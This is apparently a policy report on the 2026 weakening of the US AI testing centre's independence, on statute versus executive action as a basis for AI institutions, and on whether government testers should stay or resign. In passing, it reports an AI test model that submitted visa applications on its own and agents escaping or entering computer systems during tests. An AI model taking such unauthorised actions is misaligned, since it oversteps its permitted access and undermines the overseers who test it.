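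This report and the one on Kimi K3 use American models for comparison, but the centre does not seem to have published a report devoted to an American model since June. The pause may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the centre's public assessments already focused more on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and April 2026. But in the summer of 2026 the centre was also testing American models whose release the government had restricted or delayed, and the public has not seen those results.

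The DualChem benchmark shows how some results can still reach the public. Scale and the centre developed its 600 questions under a research agreement from February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to carry out a chemical synthesis. Models answered about half of them correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

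This work is useful, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. But a summary from Scale, which sells testing services to companies and governments, is a poor substitute for the government's own conclusions. Scale's representative told FedScoop that the government itself must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

#### Letters from Congress

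Within weeks of the reported pause, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had asked for publication to resume. In his letter of 30 June, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the centre. His best example of useful publication was the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had warned American businesses before they adopted the models.

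Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. Neither works for the Commerce Department, so Budd evidently thought the decision lay with the White House. The GLM-5.2 report is dated eight days after his letter, but nobody has shown a connection.

Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to complain that the centre's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. He also cited reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September. If Khanna is right about the missing findings, officials narrowed the centre's reporting even on the foreign models it was still allowed to write about.

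### Reporting lines and money

The White House began supervising the centre well before the public learned of it. According to CNA, a senior Commerce official told the news site The Information in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. That would have been around the time Burns was replaced. If the official is right, Cairncross already had a formal or semi-formal role in running the centre when he helped stop its public reports.

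A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the later plan to move three of the centre's senior officials under the same two men. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. An informal arrangement may leave no memo for Congress to examine, which would make it hard to establish who had asked for a change to a report.

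The centre's budget also limits it, though less visibly. Its $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, would pay for about 50 people at the federal pay ceiling of $197,200, with nothing left for computing, pensions or travel. The Associated Press did not report a cut, but the centre signed agreements with three more developers in May and was helping to assess models from Anthropic and OpenAI at short notice in June. With this budget it has to choose between tests, so the official who sets its priorities can decide which questions it never studies. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

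### More interest in testing, less standing for the centre

The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much weight officials had begun to give technical tests. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his company's findings about a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, called Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to warn him that controls were coming. Amodei called back after he read the letter and realised that he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the aim.

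Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that the centre and the NSA judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, so the company made more. The government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

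On this account, the centre influenced a company's product more directly in those 18 days than in most of its earlier work, in the same month that officials restricted its publications. But its tests did not start the dispute, and the heads of several agencies decided when to end it. Cybersecurity experts meanwhile wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. A published comparison from the centre could have helped settle whether Anthropic had been treated fairly.

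The centre probably lost standing because test results could now take a product off the market, and cabinet members wanted to control them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a struggle in June between Bessent, who had no formal responsibility for AI testing, and Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency. Fall was holding technical meetings at the same time, but he had neither a cabinet seat nor a White House office. By August, Warner and four other Democratic senators had to ask the administration which officials were responsible for evaluating models and under what legal authority.

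#### The accord

The September accord relies mainly on people the companies employ or hire: internal teams, outside auditors and an independent committee. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. Besides the auditors and committees, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they would stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these reported milestones requires a company to give the centre a model or an audit report. An auditor chosen and paid by a company also has a reason to please it.

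#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, his AI task force, on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

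The group adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

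Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on the accord, while Michael is building the planned system for companies to report breaches. NIST still describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, but a company whose agent escaped during a test would apparently also have to report to a system run from the Pentagon. The centre kept a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to CNA's October report, but people outside the centre will decide what happens to most of the information.

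### Independence or influence

Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that decisions about such powerful technology need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

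There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. The more immediate danger is selective publication. If the government publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models and keeps American results private, readers will get a distorted picture even if every report is accurate. Officials can fairly defend part of this pattern, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were already public, whereas tests of unreleased American models involve trade secrets and sometimes classified methods. That defence is weaker for American models that have been on sale for months, and it does not explain why findings on Chinese propaganda would disappear.

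The Commerce Department did little to protect the centre, which strengthens the argument for closeness. The department itself replaced Burns, and its secretary reportedly invited the White House to help run the centre. The dispute with Anthropic also suggests that officials listen to testers when the president wants a problem solved, and an independent centre would not do much for safety if nobody read its reports.

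Closeness to the White House has not yet brought the promised benefits. By November the centre still had $10 million and no permanent director. OSTP does not control agency budgets, so moving an official there does not by itself bring the centre more money. Testers could brief Kratsios and Cairncross every week without letting them edit reports or decide whether they are published. That would keep most of the influence and remove much of the risk, but the reported plans do not guarantee those limits.

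Congress may soon learn more about what happened. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, when their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Khanna could only ask Lutnick by letter why Burns and Fall had left and who had stopped the reports, but a committee could make officials answer under oath. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of serious incidents.

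## Executive action and statute as foundations for lasting institutions

The US centre has no statute of its own, so the White House could make its 2026 changes there without a vote in Congress. Making such changes harder to repeat would require a law, and even a law might not be enough.

### What it takes to undo each instrument

An authorising statute creates a body and defines its duties. A separate law, the appropriation, funds it. The table lists the instruments roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

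| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | A new memo from the same office | The budget office's 2024 rules on agencies' use of AI |
| Executive order | The president's signature | Biden's AI order |
| Regulation | A new regulation, usually with public comment and reasons that a court can review | The AI diffusion rule |
| Appropriation | An act of Congress during the year; after that it lapses unless Congress renews it | The US centre's $10 million |
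| Authorising statute | A House majority, in practice 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature; or two-thirds of both houses without it | The proposed law on the US centre |
| Independent commission | The same as a statute; until June 2026 the president also needed a reason to dismiss its members | The Federal Trade Commission |
| EU regulation | A Commission proposal, a majority in the European Parliament, and 15 of 27 governments representing 65% of the population | The AI Act |

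Appropriations are awkward to rank because a president cannot lawfully cancel one alone, yet it disappears if Congress does nothing.

An executive order also cannot change a statute. Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" applies only to official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now it keeps Congress's definition of artificial intelligence. The president could therefore rename the centre by himself but could not change the term for the technology in federal law.

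### Why opponents help design agencies

The political scientist Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why agencies created by statute often work badly. The groups that win a new agency know that their rivals may control it later, so they write detailed duties, deadlines and procedures into the law. These rules constrain a hostile successor, but they also constrain the agency's own staff.

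Passing a law to create an agency in the United States nearly always requires compromise, so the agency's opponents also influence its design. They have no reason to want it to succeed, so they ask for slow procedures, divided authority and many chances to appeal. One of Moe's cases is workplace safety. In 1970 Congress gave the Labor Department the job of making rules, but put research in a different department and set up a separate commission to hear employers' appeals.

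In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that a change in who held political power was a main cause. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he found that agencies protected from presidential control, for example by fixed terms for their leaders, lasted longer than others. William Howell and Lewis's study of 425 agencies, *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), had shown that those created by executive action had much less of this protection than those created by legislation.

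These findings suggest that bodies created by statute last longer, but they don't prove that the legal form is the cause. Congress may protect agencies that already have strong support and would have lasted longer anyway. Presidents also use executive orders for bodies they intend to be temporary.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an official can spend a year working on either an executive order or a bill. The order has a 90% chance of adoption, and each year after that a 25% chance of repeal. The bill has a 20% chance of passing and a 3% yearly chance of repeal. If *p* is the chance of adoption, *r* the yearly chance of repeal and *N* the number of years that matter, then:

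expected years in force = p × (1 − (1 − r)^N) ÷ r

Over ten years this gives:

order: 0.90 × (1 − 0.75^10) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 3.4 years

statute: 0.20 × (1 − 0.97^10) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.75 years

With no time limit, the formula becomes p ÷ r, which gives 3.6 years for the order and 6.7 for the statute. The statute overtakes the order only in year 26. On these numbers, the order is the better choice for someone who expects the most dangerous period for AI to fall within the next decade, unless the bill's chance of passing rises above about 39%.

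The formula counts a year under a weak or unenforced law the same as a year under a strong, enforced one. It also treats the risk of repeal as constant over time, although executive orders are most at risk when the presidency changes party. The two options can also be combined, since an order can set up a body that Congress later puts into law.

### How statutes fail

#### Money, vacancies and enforcement

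Congress can defund a body without repealing the law that created it, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Presidents have less freedom. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress does not agree within 45 days of session. But in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion of foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. Its interim order indicated that private groups probably cannot sue to enforce the act, which would leave enforcement mostly to Congress and its auditors.

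An administration can also try to remove the staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by statute in 2010, and the administration has been trying to cut most of its workforce. After the bureau revised its plan, an appeals court asked the trial judge on 19 June 2026 to decide whether to change or end the injunction that had restrained the cuts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *National Treasury Employees Union V. Vought* (2026).

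Vacancies do the most damage to boards that legally need a quorum, a minimum number of members, to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and could not decide cases. The US centre has no board, so an acting director can keep it running, though with less standing.

Non-enforcement is the hardest failure to challenge. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and from January 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to act in a particular case. A general policy of ignoring a law is easier to challenge, but someone with standing must still sue.

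#### The president's power to dismiss

The 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress protect the members of some commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court overturned it on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his priorities. The Court held that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so people who exercise it for him must be removable at will.

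The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors' protection the Court upheld the same day because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

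An AI commission with the power to make rules or sue companies would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*. A body that only tested models and published results might have a better claim to independence, because the Court left open whether officials who exercise no executive power can keep their protection from removal. Congress may therefore have to choose between a regulator that can block a model's release but whose leaders any president can replace, and a testing body whose leaders are protected but that cannot block a release.

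Congress still has other ways to limit presidential control. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate confirmation, quorum rules, and a supermajority vote for major decisions, so that a commission split between the parties would need at least one vote from the minority. All of these make an agency slower. A commission that needs four of five votes for major decisions would need four even to respond to an escaped AI model.

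Whether *Slaughter* reaches ordinary civil servants is disputed. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "extraordinarily broad" and could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. A narrower reading in Lawfare limits the ruling to principal officers, the senior officials who answer directly to the president, because the majority did not cite the separate precedents on lower-ranking staff and Justice Gorsuch's concurrence describes the holding in terms of principal officers.

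An important ruling in October 2026 supported the narrower reading. Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, held that dismissals based only on the president's constitutional powers violated civil-service law. According to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, he wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. A higher court could still disagree.

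#### The new schedule for policy posts

The administration has also weakened job protection without relying on the Constitution. On 3 June 2026, Trump moved nearly 8,000 career posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Employees in these posts keep their career status but lose the usual dismissal procedures and appeals. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports an official's estimate that 97% of the posts were at grade 15 of the General Schedule or above. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, said there would be no loyalty tests and that the purpose was to remove people whose views interfered with carrying out lawful orders.

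The change has been in force since the order, and several lawsuits challenge it. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that Congress exempted policy posts from these protections only to cover political appointees, and that the president cannot use the exemption for career staff. The government once expected to move about 50,000 posts, but its list is now shorter. A short list of senior staff is easier to defend in court because they often do make policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges*.

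A specialist who only runs tests is an unlikely target, but the unit head who turns the results into a recommendation is a more likely one. The president can also add posts later. A statute creating the centre would not by itself protect the unit head.

### How the EU amended its own law

The AI Act is harder to repeal than any American instrument in the table, but the EU amended it before one of its main parts took effect. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

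The process took about eight months. The high hurdles to amending an EU law protect it from one hostile government, but they do little once the Commission, the Parliament and most governments want a change. They did rule out anything as abrupt as Trump's revocation of Biden's order. The duties are still law, and the amendment added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of real people and of children. Duties are probably easiest to postpone before anyone has had to follow them.

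### Proposals in Washington after the November elections

The bill to put the US centre into law has the least opposition. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current funding, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

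The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Moe would expect something close to this, because sponsors accept a smaller agency in exchange for votes. An authorisation is also only permission to spend, so Congress would have to appropriate the money every year. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but the commerce secretary would still control it.

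The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with requirements that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

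The main dispute is over state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not yet the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, Lau and colleagues report.

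A third idea is an industry-funded regulator. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported that month that the White House was considering a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, most must join by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version would not depend on yearly appropriations. Its staff would not be federal employees, so it could pay them more, and the new schedule would not apply to them.

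Without a law that made membership compulsory, a private AI regulator would be one more voluntary arrangement, like the White House's September accord with the AI companies, and the companies it judged would fund it. Courts have also begun to question how much power a private regulator can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the government had reviewed the decision.

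The elections improved the prospects for stricter bills, but less than the headlines suggested. Sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills when the new Congress meets in January. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 senators and up to 31 representatives to override a Trump veto. The bill on the centre could plausibly attract that support. A FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author would have more trouble, and an industry-funded regulator would need votes from Democrats who have just promised to investigate the industry.

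### Britain and the American states

UK AISI also has no basis in statute. It is part of a government department, so the prime minister was able to move responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without a vote in Parliament, and a later prime minister could close it the same way. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make UK AISI an independent body by law and turn AI companies' testing promises into legal duties. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

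The institute has nevertheless survived a change of government and several prime ministers, and its budget has grown. Support from both main parties has so far protected it as a statute is meant to. That support could disappear faster than a law, but British statutes offer less protection than American ones because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal them.

State laws give American AI rules a separate foundation. A president cannot revoke them, although Trump has tried to weaken them. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither an executive order nor an agency statement can override a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase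 State AI*, 2026). Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Pressure may still weaken state laws that executive orders cannot override. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024. Elon Musk's AI company and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. Under Trahan's new outline, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive wherever they were stricter than the federal law, though someone would have to decide what counts as stricter.

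### The case against entrenching early

Entrenchment means designing a measure so that a later government finds it hard to undo. It protects mistakes as well as good rules, and the 10^26 threshold is the obvious candidate for such a mistake. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. That is far below the threshold, so its developer would have no obligations under the rule. In California only a new law can change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can adjust the one in the EU's Act without new legislation.

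A second objection follows from *Slaughter*. Congress might give an AI agency strong powers on the assumption that experts will run it. A president could then replace the experts and keep the powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch pointed out that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back, since few presidents would sign away their own authority. Before making a new agency permanent, supporters of AI safety should therefore ask how a hostile administration would use it.

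Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed three-year federal ban on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, replied that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules burden small firms the most.

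Waiting is also risky, because Congress seldom passes major technology laws and an opportunity that ends in 2027 might not return for years. Legislators can reduce the risk of a bad rule by putting into statute only the parts that are likely to remain sound. A statute could guarantee a testing body's existence and its right to publish, and require serious incidents to be reported. It could leave thresholds and test methods to regulation, with a compulsory review every two years. A hostile agency could still use that flexibility to raise a threshold until no company met it, so the law would also need to limit how far officials could change it without going back to Congress.

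## Whether to stay or resign under a hostile administration

Even a testing body with its own statute can come under leaders who reject its staff's aims. Suppose a tester learns that her unit will no longer publish its test results for American models. She thinks the decision is dangerous, though it is probably lawful. The table lists her honest options, from mildest to most drastic.

| Option | What the tester does | Main cost or limit |
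|---|---|---|
| Comply | Goes on testing and says nothing | Managers may take silence for agreement |
| Argue internally | Asks her managers to reverse or narrow the decision | Depends on managers who listen |
| Record dissent | Puts a signed objection on file | Helps a later inquiry, but marks her as a critic |
| Use a whistleblower channel | Reports to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress | Covers wrongdoing and serious danger, not bad policy |
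| Ask for a transfer | Moves to work she can defend | The practice continues without her |
| Resign quietly | Leaves without criticising anyone in public | Outsiders never learn why |
| Resign publicly | Leaves and explains her reasons | Ends her access, and perhaps her career in government |

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civilian staff, but protects them only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The tester would not be protected for reporting a publication policy she merely considers unwise, but she might be for reporting that someone hid a flaw that could help attackers shut down a hospital. She can take company secrets or, through the proper procedure, classified findings to an inspector general,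 but not to a newspaper.

In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2021) describes how one such report succeeded. In 2019 an intelligence official alleged that President Trump had made a corrupt phone call to a foreign leader and that the White House had hidden the transcript on a classified server. He first got word to a CIA lawyer. The agency's general counsel contacted White House lawyers, and the lawyer who had hidden the transcript was among those who then looked into the matter. Fearing a cover-up, the official approached a congressional aide and filed a formal complaint with the intelligence agencies' inspector general. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

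The official's first report went back to the people he was complaining about, so he needed an independent channel for reporting. Such channels are weaker now because Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and the head of the Office of Special Counsel in early 2025.

### Covert obstruction

Covert obstruction differs from the options in the table, all of which are visible to the tester's managers or to a body with a legal duty to hear complaints. In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), the public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary used the term "guerrilla government" for career officials who work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret. They leak documents, delay work or let a superior make an avoidable mistake. In one of her cases, officials in Nevada worked with environmental groups, without their superiors' knowledge, to get water for drying wetlands. Clark records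 that after the 2016 election some commentators openly recommended "slow-rolling" offensive policies.

The democratic objection to obstruction is that voters can remove a government but not a tester who deliberately loses a file. Obstruction also works only while it stays secret, so nobody can argue with the official or correct her if she is wrong. An official who considers AI risk a fantasy could use the same methods to withhold an alarming report from a government that wanted to read it.

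O'Leary did not condemn all the guerrillas she studied. Some were right about the policy, and some had turned to secrecy after managers ignored them. That gives managers good reason to take dissent seriously, but it does little to justify deception, since an official can openly refuse an unlawful order. If the deception were exposed, it would also confirm the suspicion that people worried about AI enter government to pursue their own agenda.

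### Why Americans usually leave quietly

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty holds them back from leaving, which gives voice time to work. But voice is stronger when the threat of exit is credible, because a manager who knows a tester will never resign can safely ignore her. Exit also harms the organisation, because the people who care most about quality often leave first.

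Hirschman was struck by how few American officials had resigned over the Vietnam War. He thought presidents had tamed the doubters by giving them the role of official dissenter. Colleagues listened politely, knowing in advance what the dissenter would say, and the dissenter felt he had done his duty. Hirschman also noticed that officials can find it harder to leave as a policy gets worse, because they believe things would be even worse without them.

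*Resignation in Protest*, by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck, counts resignations from senior posts in the twentieth century. It treats a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government clearly and by name at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Robert Shapiro's 1976 book review gives the main results.

| | United States | Britain |
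|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Public protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck blamed an American ethic of "team play" that punishes people who break ranks. British ministers sit in Parliament, so one who resigns keeps a seat, a platform and a political base. Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment that would fill the American Cabinet with members of Congress.

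Shapiro doubted that one could conclude much from the figures. A protester might fail to return because his party lost the next election, or because he no longer wanted a government job. The British numbers also describe ministers, whose resignations can be more public than those of officials, so they are weak evidence about a tester at UK AISI. When Robin Cook resigned from the Cabinet over the Iraq War in March 2003, he explained himself to a packed House of Commons. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned the same week because she considered the invasion unlawful, but the public could not read her letter until two years later.

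### What officials do under presidents they oppose

Most American officials stay. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, estimated the yearly chance of leaving among about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011, allowing for age, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment. In a new president's first year, departures among career senior executives, the top layer of the civil service, rose from about 7.7% to 9.3%, or roughly 110 extra departures from a corps of 7,000.

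Politics affected departures more in some agencies than in others. Bolton and colleagues used expert ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. Where an agency's leaning clashed with a new president's and its work was a low priority for him, an estimated 25.9% of career senior executives left within three years, against 19.8% in high-priority agencies with no clash and no transition. Specialists and managers just below the top were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because they hoped to get the vacated jobs. Most testers are closer to this group than to the senior executives.

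Officials who stay can respond in several ways. According to Bolton and colleagues, *What Motivates Bureaucrats* (Golden 2000), a study of career officials under President Reagan, found that many remained in their agencies. Some spoke out and resisted, while others carried out his policies loyally or passively.

Officials who stay may also work less well. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party leanings of almost two million people. Political appointees changed with the president, but the party balance of the civil service hardly changed, and overall departures did not rise meaningfully around transitions. Officials of the president's party did not get noticeably better pay.

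Spenkuch and colleagues then examined about 1.1 million contracts from 2004 to 2019, handled by some 15,000 procurement officers. They compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those the same officer handled under other presidents. Under the other party's president, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's original value, or around $10,000 on a $1 million contract. The average overrun was 18.6%, so this was an increase of about 6%. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu's 2021 working paper had estimated an 8% increase. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and was concentrated in larger contracts, where an officer's effort matters more.

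Neither workload nor promotion prospects seemed to explain the difference. Staff surveys suggested lower morale, but they were anonymous, so the researchers had to guess respondents' politics from their department, sex and minority status. The results contain no evidence of sabotage. A tester's work also depends heavily on effort and judgement, so a similar loss is plausible. However, party registration is a poor guide to views on AI.

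Both studies end before 2025, when about 150,000 federal employees accepted an offer to resign in return for months of paid leave. Few of those departures can count as protests.

### The case for staying

A tester who decides to stay usually reasons that she can still prevent harm, that her replacement would do worse, and that her presence lends the government little legitimacy.

Whether the tester can prevent harm depends on her leeway to push back, which the legal philosopher David Luban calls *Spielraum*. His *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021) argues that no official has any without allies or at least silent sympathisers. To gauge hers, she could list the decisions her work has changed in the past six months. If she can name only meetings where colleagues heard her out, she may have become one of Hirschman's tame dissenters. The US centre's staff had some leeway in June 2026, when Anthropic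 reportedly made further changes after the centre and the NSA judged its first ones inadequate.

The claim that a loyalist will replace anyone who resigns is often a guess. Spenkuch and colleagues found that the hiring of career senior executives shifted with the party in power, as did, to a lesser extent, the hiring of staff outside the normal competition. Both shifts were small compared with those among political appointees, so an ordinary tester's successor is unlikely to be a loyalist. A more realistic risk is that the post stays vacant, because hiring and clearance are slow.

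A less competent replacement might even do less damage. Newland (2021), in *Response*, recalls facing the choice as a career lawyer at the Justice Department during the first two years of Trump's first term. In a December 2020 *New York Times* essay, she argued that careful lawyers had made bad policies easier to defend in court, and that the administration would have achieved less with weaker lawyers. Her argument applies to people who draft or defend a policy, but hardly to a tester who looks for flaws, because an incompetent tester finds fewer.

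How much legitimacy people lend a government by working for it depends on their rank and reputation. Clark quotes the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, who wrote in 2016 that accepting a political appointment is "an act of affiliation" in a way that a career job is not. A famous researcher also lends a government much more legitimacy than an unknown engineer, who lends it almost none. The more respected the US centre's staff are, the more it reassures customers when a company cites them, as Anthropic did when it relaunched Fable 5.

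### The case for resigning

The argument for leaving also has premises that may be false. The first is that the work is wrong enough to justify resigning, which is easier to argue about a falsified report than a withheld one. Even a serious wrong does not always require resignation. Luban argued in 2016 that officials must refuse to take part in an isolated abuse but could otherwise keep their jobs. Wittes thought that people whose work was unconnected to any abuse had no reason to leave.

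Resigning must also achieve more than objecting from inside, which is more likely when many officials or senior ones take part. Clark counted more than 100 principled resignations under the first Trump administration, many of them coordinated, and concluded that the most effective tactic was a joint threat to resign by powerful officials. In January 2021 senior Justice Department officials told Trump they would resign together if he replaced the acting attorney general with someone ready to support his claims of election fraud, and he dropped the plan. In Britain, new principles protecting advisers' right to speak followed within five months of the resignations after David Nutt's dismissal.

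Technical staff have less power, and threatening to leave has little force when their employer is trying to cut staff. On 25 February 2025, 21 engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers resigned together from the former US Digital Service, a White House unit that had improved government websites and software. Trump had turned it into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. The 21 were about a third of the staff who remained from before the change. In a letter obtained by the Associated Press, they wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, put sensitive data at risk or "dismantle critical public services". Musk replied that they were political holdovers whom he would have fired anyway. The letter put their reasons on record and made news around the world, but the cuts went on.

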